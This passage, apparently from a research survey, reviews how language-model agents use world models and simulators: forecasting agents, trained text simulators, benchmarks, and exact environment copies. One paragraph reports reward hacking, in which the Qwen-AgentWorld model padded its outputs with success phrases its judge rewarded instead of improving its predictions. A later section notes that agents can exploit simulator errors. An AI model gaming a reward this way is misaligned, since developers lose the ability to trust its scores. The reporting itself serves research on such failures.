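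Zhang and colleagues tested WorldEvolver on two text games, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). The memories made its predictions much more accurate. With the open model Gemma-4-26B, the share of predictions that matched the real next observation word for word rose from 4% to 53% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 52% in ScienceWorld.

Success rates changed much less. The team tested two styles of agent in each of the two games and gave each agent five attempts per task. Averaged over these four settings, WorldEvolver raised Gemma's success rate from 34.2% to 39.0%. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini averaged 56.2% without a world model and 56.1% with WorldEvolver. Its success rate rose in two settings and fell in the other two, all within the margin of error. The team attributes this to GPT-5.4-mini already being able to infer most effects of its actions.

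Less accurate world models did real harm. With an earlier method called Imagine-then-Plan, one GPT-5.4-mini agent's success in ALFWorld fell from 50% to 31%.

In another experiment, success depended only loosely on accurate prediction. When the team erased the memories before each run, the share of exact predictions in ScienceWorld fell from 52% to 21%. When they erased them before each task in the planning test, success fell by only about one percentage point, although the agent could still learn across its five attempts. A wrong prediction does no harm if it does not change the action, or if the agent can correct the action afterwards. Agents can recover from most mistakes in text games, so these results are weak evidence about tasks in which a wrong click cannot be undone.

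### Training the agent to forecast as it reasons

The third repair removes the separate world model. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to write a forecast, then its reasoning, then its action. The forecast describes what will probably happen under the current plan and gives a percentage chance of success.

In early experiments, they simply fine-tuned a model on examples of such forecasts. It learned to write text that looked like a forecast but was often wrong, a problem they call the format-capability gap. Their solution has three stages:

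1. The model trains on a very large collection of recorded agent sessions. At random points, a language model has inserted a summary of what happened later in the session and an estimate of the chance of success. Learning to predict these summaries teaches the model how sessions tend to unfold.
2. It then trains on a smaller set of examples that teach it when and how to write a forecast.
3. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for completing the task, for naming keywords that later appear in the session, and for stating an accurate chance of success.

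The reward for the agent's stated chance of success, q, is I − (q − I)², where I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that states 80% receives 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. If it had stated 30% before the failure, it would have received −0.09. The average reward is highest when the stated chance equals the true one. This discourages overconfidence, which the training would otherwise encourage because it also rewards the agent's actions for high stated confidence.

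The experiments tested a 2-billion-parameter model on question answering with a search engine. Before reinforcement learning, teaching the model only the forecast format lowered its average score from 38.2 to 37.4. After the first training stage, teaching the same format raised the score from 39.9 to 41.8, which supports the idea that the model has to gain the ability before it learns the format.

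The full method, with all three stages, scored 50.6, compared with 46.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.4 for the best rival method that also trains on predicted futures. A version that forecast future states but not the chance of success scored 48.7. The full method solved 29.5% of competition mathematics problems on average, compared with 28.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 28.6% for the rival method.

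The team did not test the agent on web tasks. The agent forecasts the result of one plan at a time, so a forecast may show that a plan looks poor, but nothing makes the agent compare alternatives as WebDreamer does. Because the same network produces the forecast and the action, no separate component checks the forecast for invented states while the agent is running.

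## Language models trained to simulate websites, terminals and tools

WebDreamer predicts the result of one click and then goes back to the real page. A text world model can also replace the environment for a whole task. The agent types a command, the model generates the response, and the agent continues from that response. Developers can use such a simulator to train agents, much as Dreamer trains its policy in imagination, or to let an agent rehearse an action it cannot undo, but the two uses need different kinds of accuracy.

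### Learning from recorded sessions

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators for five text environments. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are the household and science games on which WorldEvolver was tested. TextWorld generates adventure games with rooms, keys and locked doors. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and StableToolBench consists of single requests to online services.

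The team had GPT-4o attempt tasks and recorded both successful and failed sessions, 40,000 in each of the three games and 70,000 in WebShop. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing requests. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write the environment's next response from the session so far and the latest action. The models also predict a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.

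The table shows exact-match accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if both the response and the reward match the real ones. The middle column gives the highest accuracy among seven larger models that had only three examples in the prompt.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
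| TextWorld (adventure games) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0% | 48.9% |

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the simulator's prompt described the full starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards, so the simulator only had to learn the rules of the game. Nobody can write such a description for an online shop or a bank's database. When asked for the codes of Japanese banks, the trained model returned a correctly formatted list of invented banks, with codes such as 01234567.

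Exact match can also be too strict. When the agent examined a door in TextWorld, the real game returned "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the simulator wrote that the door looked well-built. The difference has no effect on the game but counts as an error.

More data helped most where there were more facts to learn. Accuracy in the three games levelled off at about 20,000 sessions. In WebShop it kept rising up to about 70,000, and for tool calls it was still rising at 160,000.

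### Replaying simulated plans in the real environment

If each prediction in WebShop independently had a 79% chance of being exactly right, all the predictions in a seven-step shopping trip would be right only 19% of the time. But many errors concern text that the agent ignores. Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether plans made in the simulator work in the real environment. After an agent completed a task in the simulator, they repeated its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start.

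GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4% of tasks in the real WebShop, and its simulated sessions succeeded in 16.5% of replays. The ratio of replay success to real success is therefore 0.56. Averaged over seven agents, this ratio for the Qwen simulator was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

An agent's success in a simulator is a poor guide to its success in the real environment. GPT-4o-mini won every simulated TextWorld game, but only 69% of its action sequences also won in the real game.

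Simulated WebShop sessions diverge from real ones mainly because of the search page. The simulator has to guess which products the shop would list, and an agent that picks a wrongly predicted product may have nothing to click on in the replay. When the team started GPT-4o's simulated sessions from real search results, the consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Later pages are easier to predict because they mostly follow from what the agent has already seen and clicked. The team reports this result for only one agent, but it suggests using the real shop to look up facts, since searching does no harm, and simulating only the steps that commit the agent to something.

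The simulator was also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o, the source of its training data. In ScienceWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o sessions had a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of sessions from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised the ratio to 0.81. Robot simulators trained only on expert demonstrations had a similar weakness.

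A newer experiment shows how a single false rule can invalidate a simulated session. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to simulate ALFWorld without training it to do so. An agent that solved 93% of tasks in the real game solved 97% in the simulator, but only 3% of the simulated sessions worked when replayed in the real game. In one session, the agent used a "put" command, which ALFWorld does not support. The real game does nothing in response, but the simulator reported that the object was in place. Its later responses were all consistent with that false state, so the agent never found out that the correct command was "move".

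Their own system, Trace2Env, also works without training the model. It turns recorded sessions into a reference guide of commands, rules and examples, which the simulator reads before each response, and it keeps a separate record of the current state. With 40 recorded ALFWorld sessions, success in the simulator fell to 88%, while success on replay rose to 85%. In ScienceWorld, replay success rose from 18 of 40 tasks (45%) to 24 (60%), a difference that could be due to chance.

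### A check before the checkout

Buying a product ends a WebShop session, so the agent cannot correct a wrong order. Li and colleagues used WebShop to test whether a simulator can prevent irreversible mistakes. Before the agent checks out, the simulator predicts the result. The agent buys the product if the simulator predicts success; otherwise it keeps shopping and can try to check out again later. The table gives the share of tasks completed successfully, by the maximum number of times the simulator could check a purchase.

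| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
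| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

The test set has 200 tasks, so taken alone, GPT-4o's gain of 5.5 points with up to 10 checks could be due to chance. But all seven agents did better with checks than without, however many were allowed, so checking probably helps. The benefit was small for the strongest agents. GPT-5 gained at most 2.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most 4.

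Allowing more checks often made the results worse. According to the team, each check adds text to the session and changes what the agent does next, which can take it into situations where the simulator is less accurate. A simpler reason may also be that more checks give the simulator more chances to approve a bad order. If it wrongly approves one bad order in five, and an agent proposes ten different bad orders, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

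The test is limited as evidence about safety because the table does not separate wrong purchases, which are the harm, from tasks the agent never finished. Suppose an agent makes 50 correct purchases and 50 wrong ones, and the check stops 30 of the wrong ones without leading to a correct purchase instead. The success rate would still be 50%, although wrong purchases would have fallen from 50 to 20. Wrong purchases could also rise while the success rate stayed the same, because the rate does not measure how many bad orders the simulator approved.

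The check is also easier than most safety checks. An order is right if the product, size, colour and price match the user's request, and most of that information is on pages the agent can read, so the simulator is in effect proofreading the order. To predict that deleting a folder will break another program, it would need facts that are not on the screen. The guardrail tests covered later address whether models can predict such risks reliably. The team compared the check only with no check at all, so a plain instruction to reread the order before buying might have worked just as well.

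### Qwen-AgentWorld: one simulator for seven domains

Li and colleagues mostly trained a separate simulator for each environment. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released a single simulator that covers seven domains: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing and desktop computers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Both read and write only text, so a phone screen appears as a structured list of its elements.

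The training data includes more than 10 million recorded interactions. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to continue the recordings, along with specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Some tools simply repeat the request back, so the training uses only 5% of the text in such responses. Chae and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained their web model on changes instead of whole pages.
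2. It trains on 7,094 examples in which a written chain of reasoning comes before the prediction. For each example, another language model wrote three candidates, and a judge picked the best.
3. In reinforcement learning, a judge model scores each prediction. For some tasks, a program also checks whether a specific fact is right.

During the third stage, the model learned to raise its score without improving its predictions. It added phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which the judge rewarded. The team reduced this problem with the program checks and stricter instructions for the judge.

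To compare simulators, the team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 predictions drawn from real sessions. The judge, GPT-5.2, is given the environment's real output and scores each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The final score is the average, rescaled to 0–100. Having the real output makes judging much easier, because the judge only has to compare two texts. Three different judge models ranked the simulators in almost the same order.

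The judge requires different levels of precision for different outputs. If the agent wrote a file earlier in the session and now displays it, the simulated contents must match exactly. If the file existed before the session began, the judge accepts any plausible contents in the right format, because the simulator had no access to the real contents. Timestamps and process numbers can have any valid value.

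The large version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored highest overall at 58.7, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The same model without the simulator training scored 54.7. The training helped the small version more, raising its score from 47.7 to 56.4. The table shows the large version's results in six of the seven domains.

| Domain | Before simulator training | After | Best other company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
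| Software engineering | 64.4 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| Tool calls | 68.3 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Desktop | 60.9 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Terminal | 55.3 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| Web browsing | 48.6 | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Search | 30.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

Search is by far the hardest domain for every model because a simulator cannot work out what is on the internet from a query alone. Search caused the drift in WebShop for the same reason. Of the five dimensions, factual accuracy improved the most during reinforcement learning but remained the lowest throughout, while format and consistency were the strongest. The typical flawed response therefore looks right and fits the rest of the session but states something false.

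General models have since caught up. Long and colleagues used the same benchmark and judge to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 55.8 on terminals and 54.2 on web browsing with an ordinary prompt. With Trace2Env's reference work, it scored 65.4 and 59.6, well above Qwen-AgentWorld on both.

### Effects on things the action does not name

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) is a much stricter benchmark. It tests 20 models on 1,632 sessions from code, business software, games, science and dialogue, and each model must predict the result of the final action. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running the actions, and a prediction fails if any value in it is wrong.

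GPT-6 Astra predicted 49.6% of the results correctly, compared with 28.1% for the next best model, Grok 4.6, and 14.5% for the small version of Qwen-AgentWorld. Most wrong answers from the leading models were well formed but reported the wrong state. In one game, the agent tried to craft an item after using up its quota. The game should have refused, but Qwen 3.8 Max predicted success, failing to apply a limit set eleven turns earlier.

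Saban and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how far the action's effects reach:

| What the action changes | Average success, 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it only returns information | 43.5% |
| One object that it names | 27.1% |
| Several objects that it names | 27.5% |
| At least one object that it does not name | 5.1% |

The last row matters most for safety, because harmful side effects often fall on things the command never mentions. But the low score probably overstates how hard these indirect effects are to predict. Nearly all the tasks in this row are artificial audits at the end of very long sessions, and they often require the model to track numbers that never appear on the screen. The session length and hidden arithmetic may lower the score as much as the indirect effects do. GPT-6 Astra did far better than average on these tasks but still scored only 34.3%.

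### Training agents inside the simulator

A simulator with errors like these can still produce useful training data. Li and colleagues had an agent collect 1,000 successful sessions in a real environment and another 1,000 in their simulator, which also determined whether each session succeeded. They trained new agents on one set or the other. The simulated sessions worked as well as the real ones in ScienceWorld and about as well in WebShop. In ScienceWorld, an agent trained on both sets did better than agents trained on only one.

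Zuo and colleagues also used Qwen-AgentWorld as a simulator for reinforcement learning, so that an agent's own actions determined what it experienced. They first tried to improve an agent on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for everyday digital work such as scheduling, email and file management. The simulator had not been trained on data from this platform. They turned a small number of real sessions into 4,000 simulated environments by varying the starting states and tasks, then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent in them. They tested the trained agent on two benchmarks, Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench.

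| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None in simulation | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, scored 50.8 on AgentWorldBench, compared with 58.7 for Qwen-AgentWorld. Training an agent with Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator produced almost no improvement, so simulator quality evidently matters. The team did not train an agent on the real platform for comparison.

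Simulating tool calls took more preparation. When the team trained an agent in a plain simulation, its success rate on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark with 32 applications, fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. They then gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, including the contents of the hidden database, the permissions in force, and difficulties to introduce, such as occasional errors or results split over several pages. With this controlled simulation, success rose to 36.1%. On MCPMark, another tool-use benchmark, success rose from 21.5% to 24.6% with plain simulation and to 33.8% with controlled simulation. The instructions both supplied missing facts and made the practice harder, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

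For the search experiment, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds instead of having Qwen-AgentWorld imitate the real internet, because search is the domain it predicts worst. Each world had a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as smartphone sales in 2029, and the simulator acted as that world's search engine. An agent could not answer from memory, because the facts did not exist anywhere else, and it had no reason to confuse them with real ones.

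The team told the simulator to keep its search snippets incomplete, so the agent had to open pages to find full answers. They compared this with training on a live search engine, using the same starting model and the first 60 training steps of each run. They tested the agents on WideSearch, which requires filling in tables with facts from the real web. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries it found.

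| | Fictional worlds | Live search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Score on WideSearch | 50.3% | 45.6% |
| Pages opened per task, start of training | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pages opened per task, end of training | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Before training, the agent scored 34.0%. Real snippets often contain enough information, so the agent trained on live search learned to skip the full pages. The agent trained in fictional worlds learned to read them, which helps with a task that requires many details. The simulation produced better results because it provided harder practice, not because it was more accurate. A live search engine with shortened snippets might have taught the same habit, and training on live search for more than 60 steps might have eliminated the difference.

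Learning to predict can also improve an agent directly. Zuo and colleagues trained a model to predict environment responses, then tested it as an agent with no further training. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval. The share of explicit predictions in its reasoning that were correct during terminal tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. On one task, the trained model predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown address before looking up where to send the message, so the model corrected the right setting. Before this training, the model got the order wrong and ran out of time. The team did not compare this training with the same amount of training on another task, so some of the improvement may come from extra reinforcement learning in general.

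### Why errors matter less in training than in vetting

Training averages over many attempts, while a check before an action depends on one prediction. Suppose a simulator correctly judges whether deleting a folder is safe 80% of the time, and its errors are random. Over 1,000 safe deletions and 1,000 harmful ones, it approves about 800 of the safe ones and 200 of the harmful ones, so an agent can easily learn the difference. But if the simulator checks a single harmful deletion, it has a 20% chance of approving it.

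Some errors that are not random also cancel out. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) trains agents that write research programs, with a language model predicting each program's score so that nobody has to run it. The training compares several attempts at the same task and rewards each according to how far its predicted score, r̂, lies above the group's average:

Âᵢ = r̂ᵢ − (r̂₁ + ⋯ + r̂ₙ) / n

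Suppose four attempts have true scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and a simulator overestimates each by 0.3. Their differences from the average are still −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the agent learns the same thing. But a check that approves any attempt scoring at least 0.6 would approve three attempts instead of only the last. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that the method also adjusts its predicted scores against some real runs at every training step.

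An error does not cancel out if it favours a particular action. An agent trained in the simulator that accepted "put" would learn to use "put", and more training would strengthen the habit. Saban and colleagues warn of this kind of model exploitation. When a simulator is used for training, developers at least have time to notice such errors, because they can test the finished agent on real tasks before releasing it, as Zuo and colleagues did when plain simulation failed to help on Tool Decathlon.

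An imperfect simulator can also guide decisions if the agent can check them easily. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages and its score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best prompted model. A research agent used the predictions to choose among candidate programs. It ran the chosen program for real if the model's confidence was low or if the predicted score would be a new best. The agent's average results were up to 22.1% better than without the model, and it spent less time on real runs.

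A wrong prediction there usually wastes some computing time. But an agent about to delete the only copy of a folder cannot safely test the command by running it unless it has a copy of the environment.

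## Agents allowed to try actions in an exact copy of the environment

An exact copy of the environment responds to an action just as the original would, so an agent can test its plans there without relying on a model's predictions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents such a copy in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. Most did no better with it, and several did clearly worse.

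### Nine models and three conditions

The agents were nine vision-language models, which attempted four kinds of task:

- FrozenLake: cross a grid of ice to reach a gift without falling into a hole.
- Navigation: find an object in simulated rooms from a first-person view.
- PrimitiveSkill: pick up, place and push objects with a simulated robot arm.
- Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares.

An agent could take up to three actions per turn. If it had the simulator, it could instead run those actions in a clone of the current state and get back up to three images of the result, without changing the real task.

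In the first condition, the prompt did not mention the simulator. In the second, it described the simulator and let the agent decide when to use it. In the third, it required the agent to simulate before every real move. Each model attempted 684 episodes per condition.

| Model | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, compulsory | Episodes with at least one call, when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
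| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

GPT-5's one-point gain could easily be chance. The model solved 64 episodes only with the optional simulator and 58 only without it. For Llama-4-Maverick, the counts were 79 and 134, which is too large a difference to be chance.

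In Navigation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in only one of 300 episodes, yet 93 outcomes differed between the first two conditions, 46 for the better and 47 for the worse. Nearly all of those differences must come from the longer prompt or from ordinary variation between runs. The second condition therefore measures the effect of offering the model a simulator, whether or not the model uses it.

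Whether the simulator helped a model depended little on how often the model used it. GPT-5-mini called it in three times as many episodes as GPT-5, and Llama-4-Maverick called it in almost every episode and had the largest drop in performance. In robotics, a world action model doesn't have to decide whether to request a prediction, because its action expert always receives the predicted features as input.

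The team also tested the models on questions about images, with the video generator Wan2.1 as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and only the two Llama models used it for more than 10% of questions. No model's average accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. Here, prediction errors could partly explain the result, since Wan2.1 sometimes produced flawed images.

### Why compulsory simulation did so badly

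All nine models did worst when they had to simulate, partly because simulated turns counted toward the 15-turn limit on each episode. GPT-4o-mini averaged 14.4 turns per episode and used 12.3 of them to simulate, which left about two real turns. In Navigation, it averaged less than one real turn per episode.

In Qian and colleagues' figures, averaged over the nine models, episodes lasted 8.6 turns without the simulator and 12.7 with compulsory use, close to the limit. This suggests that the turn limit was a main cause, although the researchers report no meaningful difference in the number of turns between conditions and conclude that it was not. The limit probably matters less for GPT-5, which still had about seven real turns per episode, compared with 7.7 without the simulator.

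The prompts also described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", although it was an exact clone, which gave agents a reason to discount correct results. The experiment rules out wrong predictions as the cause of failure in the four action tasks, but the agents could not know that the predictions were right.

### Why more calls went with less success

Episodes with more simulator calls had lower success rates. According to Qian and colleagues, repeated calls are often a sign that the agent is confused and keeps querying the simulator instead of turning the results it already has into a plan.

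The link between simulation calls and failure would appear even if the calls did no harm. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, so failed episodes tend to last longer and leave more time for calls. For example, an agent that simulates on every third turn makes one call if it succeeds on turn 3, but five if it still hasn't succeeded by turn 15. Harder episodes may also prompt more calls, and some of the weaker models call more often.

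Calls can also cause failure by using up turns, even if the agent interprets the results well. Separating these explanations would require setting the number of calls at random while keeping the number of real turns the same.

### What to simulate, how to read it and how to act on it

Qian and colleagues divide the failures into three stages.

Agents skip simulations that would help and run others that they don't need. They also tend to test only the plan they already favour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trapped in a room can break down a metal door or crawl through a vent. Simulating both shows that only the vent works. An agent that favours the door and simulates only that plan learns that it fails, but doesn't find out that the vent works.

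The agent may misunderstand what the resulting images show. This was most common in the image questions, where vague requests produced ambiguous pictures that misled the agent further.

In the action tasks, agents often got stuck in loops or kept planning without making progress. Some acted on their first belief instead of the simulated result.

To find these patterns, the team examined 60 cases by hand and then had GPT-4o label the rest. For each case, GPT-4o compared the episode with and without the simulator and named the main reason for the difference. It agreed with the human labels in 49 of the 60 cases. Because it had to give a reason every time, it could have given one for a difference that was due to chance. The three stages are a plausible description of what goes wrong, but the shares assigned to each cause are less reliable.

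The researchers suggest having the agent propose several options, simulate each one and compare the results, as WebDreamer's code does. They also recommend training, because a model rarely learns from prompts when simulation is worthwhile. None of the nine models had been trained to use the simulator, and all are now old. The researchers left out Claude and Gemini because of cost.

### Training agents to use a simulator

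Later work suggests that training helps. In *World Models Meet Language Models*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem with Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely chose to use a video simulator and did not reliably benefit when forced to. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to decide whether to simulate, judge whether the resulting video is credible, and decide how much to rely on it.

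During training, a second model is given a video of what really happened, tries alternatives to each of the small model's decisions and scores them. A correct answer adds a point to the score, while each simulation, each bad video accepted and each good one rejected lowers it. The trained model answered 72.3% of questions about mazes and box puzzles correctly, compared with 61.8% for a version that had only imitated examples. It called the simulator for 42.5% of questions. Forcing it to simulate every time lowered its score to 68.6%.

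Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Imagination*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to request imagined camera views when it answers questions about a scene. The reward had a large effect on how often the model used this tool:

| Reward, in addition to correct answers | Questions with a simulator call | Score on MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus when simulation beats answering directly | 4.9% | 34.3% |
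| Small bonus for any use of the simulator | 98.1% | 36.1% |
| Bonus for use first, then also for beating a direct answer | 61.5% | 38.8% |

With only the first bonus, the model almost stopped using the simulator before it had learned to use it well. The final version learned how to use the simulator before learning when to use it.

The team also tested the trained model with the simulator switched off. On questions about relative position, the original model scored 30.8%. After training, it scored 36.4% without the simulator, 40.1% when forced to use it and 42.3% when it could choose. About half of the improvement therefore came from the training itself rather than from using the simulator.

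In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a text agent to choose how many steps to imagine before each action, with a small penalty for every imagined step. To create training examples, they tried different numbers of steps and picked the one that made an expert's next action most likely, after subtracting the penalty. With Qwen2.5-7B, the trained agent succeeded in 85.1% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 67.9% for imitation alone. But the best competing method, which learned to predict outcomes during training and did not imagine them at run time, reached 82.8%.

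All three teams used learned simulators, and the first two tested answers to questions instead of actions. Their results show that models can learn to use a simulator selectively, but they don't show how well a trained agent would use an exact copy of the environment in Qian and colleagues' tasks.

### Software can often be copied

Much software is easy to copy, so an agent can try actions in an exact copy of it. A robot needs a learned model or a hand-written simulator instead, because nobody can make an exact copy of a kitchen for it to practise in. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that can save the state of the environment (a snapshot), restore a saved state (a rollback), and start a separate branch from a saved state (a fork). Forks let an agent try two approaches while keeping them separate.

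To test whether a folder can be deleted, an agent could take a snapshot, delete the folder, run the programs that might need it, and roll back if one of them fails. This avoids having to predict which program depends on which file, a major advantage given how badly the models tested on GlobeBench predicted a command's effects on things the command does not name.

The test reveals only damage that the agent checks for and that appears before the test ends. A program that needs the folder but runs once a month may not fail until weeks after the agent has deleted the folder in the real environment. Qian and colleagues' experiment showed that the agent may also ignore or misread a correct result. The guardrail study covered later tests a similar idea in its sandbox condition.

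Copying also takes time and memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that an agent that has to restart a program from a saved file whenever it returns to an earlier state either explores fewer alternatives or incurs a large overhead for each one. The paper proposes forking the running session instead. Lighter methods are enough for some tasks, but *Returning to Development States* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that they can lose progress stored in a database, a running service or an installed package, all of which a full snapshot preserves.

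Where a cheap and complete copy is available, a learned model may be unnecessary. In several common situations, there is no such copy:

- **Outside services.** Planarian's forks keep local files and processes separate. They can do the same for data on a remote service only if that service supports separate branches, which a customer's bank is unlikely to do.
- **Messages and payments.** A rollback restores the agent's computer but does not unsend an email or return a payment. If a copy is still connected to the internet, an email sent as a test is a real email.
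- **Other people.** A copy of a mailbox does not include the recipient, so it cannot show how that person will react.
- **Large or private data.** A company's workspace may contain millions of records with different access rules. As Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, copying it may be impractical or forbidden.

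Developers can disconnect the copy from outside services and replace each one with a stand-in. But each stand-in is itself a simulator, and its responses may be wrong.

### Predicting with read-only access to the original

Li and colleagues propose a middle way called Agentic World Modeling (AWM). The data stays where it is, and the simulator looks up what it needs. Before the agent changes anything, it plans several complete attempts at a task. For each action in an attempt, a separate call to the language model predicts the environment's response:

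1. The simulator may send up to six read-only queries to the live system, such as listing a directory or looking up a customer.
2. It can run Python code on the results. If an action would replace one word throughout a document, the code makes the replacement in a temporary copy of the text, so the model doesn't have to retype it.
3. It returns the predicted response, and the agent plans its next action.

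The live system does not change during planning, so the simulator has to infer the effects of earlier imagined actions from the record of the attempt. The model then scores all the attempts, and only the best one runs in the live system.

In one test, a user asked how much money they had sent through the payment app Venmo that month. An older method called SIMIA, which makes each prediction from a fixed prompt, had no transaction records and predicted that there were no payments. AWM looked up the records and returned all 16 payments with the correct amounts, $1,029 in total, though it got their order and some minor details wrong.

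The simulator chooses each query after it has seen the answer to the last one. Suppose a customer record points to one of ten accounts, the account to one of ten policies, and the policy to one of ten exceptions, which determines the result. By following the chain, the simulator needs at most four reads. If it had to choose all its reads in advance, it would face 10³ = 1,000 possible locations. Li and colleagues prove that, for D such steps with K options each, the number of reads would then have to be at least

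(1 − δ − 1/β) × Kᴰ,

where δ is the acceptable error rate and β is the number of bits in the answer. For an error rate of 10% and a 20-bit answer, that is 850 reads. This is a worst case, and many lookups are simpler. In the experiments, choosing all six reads in advance cost 5.4 percentage points on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 15.9 on the hardest.

### How AWM compares with acting for real

On tests of customer service (τ-bench), everyday apps (AppWorld) and office work (OfficeBench), AWM's success rate was on average 40.07 percentage points higher than SIMIA's. Although AWM needed no training as a simulator, it also beat the 35-billion-parameter Qwen-AgentWorld by an average of 12.36 points.

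Both of those alternatives also work from predictions, so a comparison with real attempts is more informative. In the table, one real attempt means that the agent does the task once and sees the true result of each action. The last column shows 16 attempts in the real environment, which the researchers treat as the upper limit. Making that many attempts would require copies or resets.

| Model and benchmark | One real attempt | Best of 16 with AWM | Same, with four predictions per step | Best of 16 real attempts |
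|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, τ-bench | 64.0% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4, AppWorld | 72.0% | 65.3% | 77.8% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OfficeBench | 47.7% | 52.7% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, τ-bench | 67.7% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AppWorld | 33.2% | 45.3% | 69.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, OfficeBench | 52.3% | 61.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

Planning 16 attempts with AWM worked better than acting once for real in five of the six rows. The exception was GPT-5.4 on AppWorld, where AWM did worse until the simulator combined four predictions for each step. With a single simulated attempt, GPT-5.4 solved 52.3% of AppWorld tasks, so planning from predictions instead of real responses lowered its score by about 20 points.

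AWM's predictions were also least accurate on AppWorld. With Qwen3.5-35B, they matched the real response 41.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% on OfficeBench. SIMIA's predictions matched 6.9% of the time on AppWorld and 5.9% on OfficeBench.

AWM simulates every action, so the agent never has to decide whether a simulation is worthwhile. Qian and colleagues' agents all did worse when they were also required to simulate, but AWM's simulated steps do not use up the agent's real turns, and ordinary code makes sure that the agent compares several attempts and carries out the one with the highest score.

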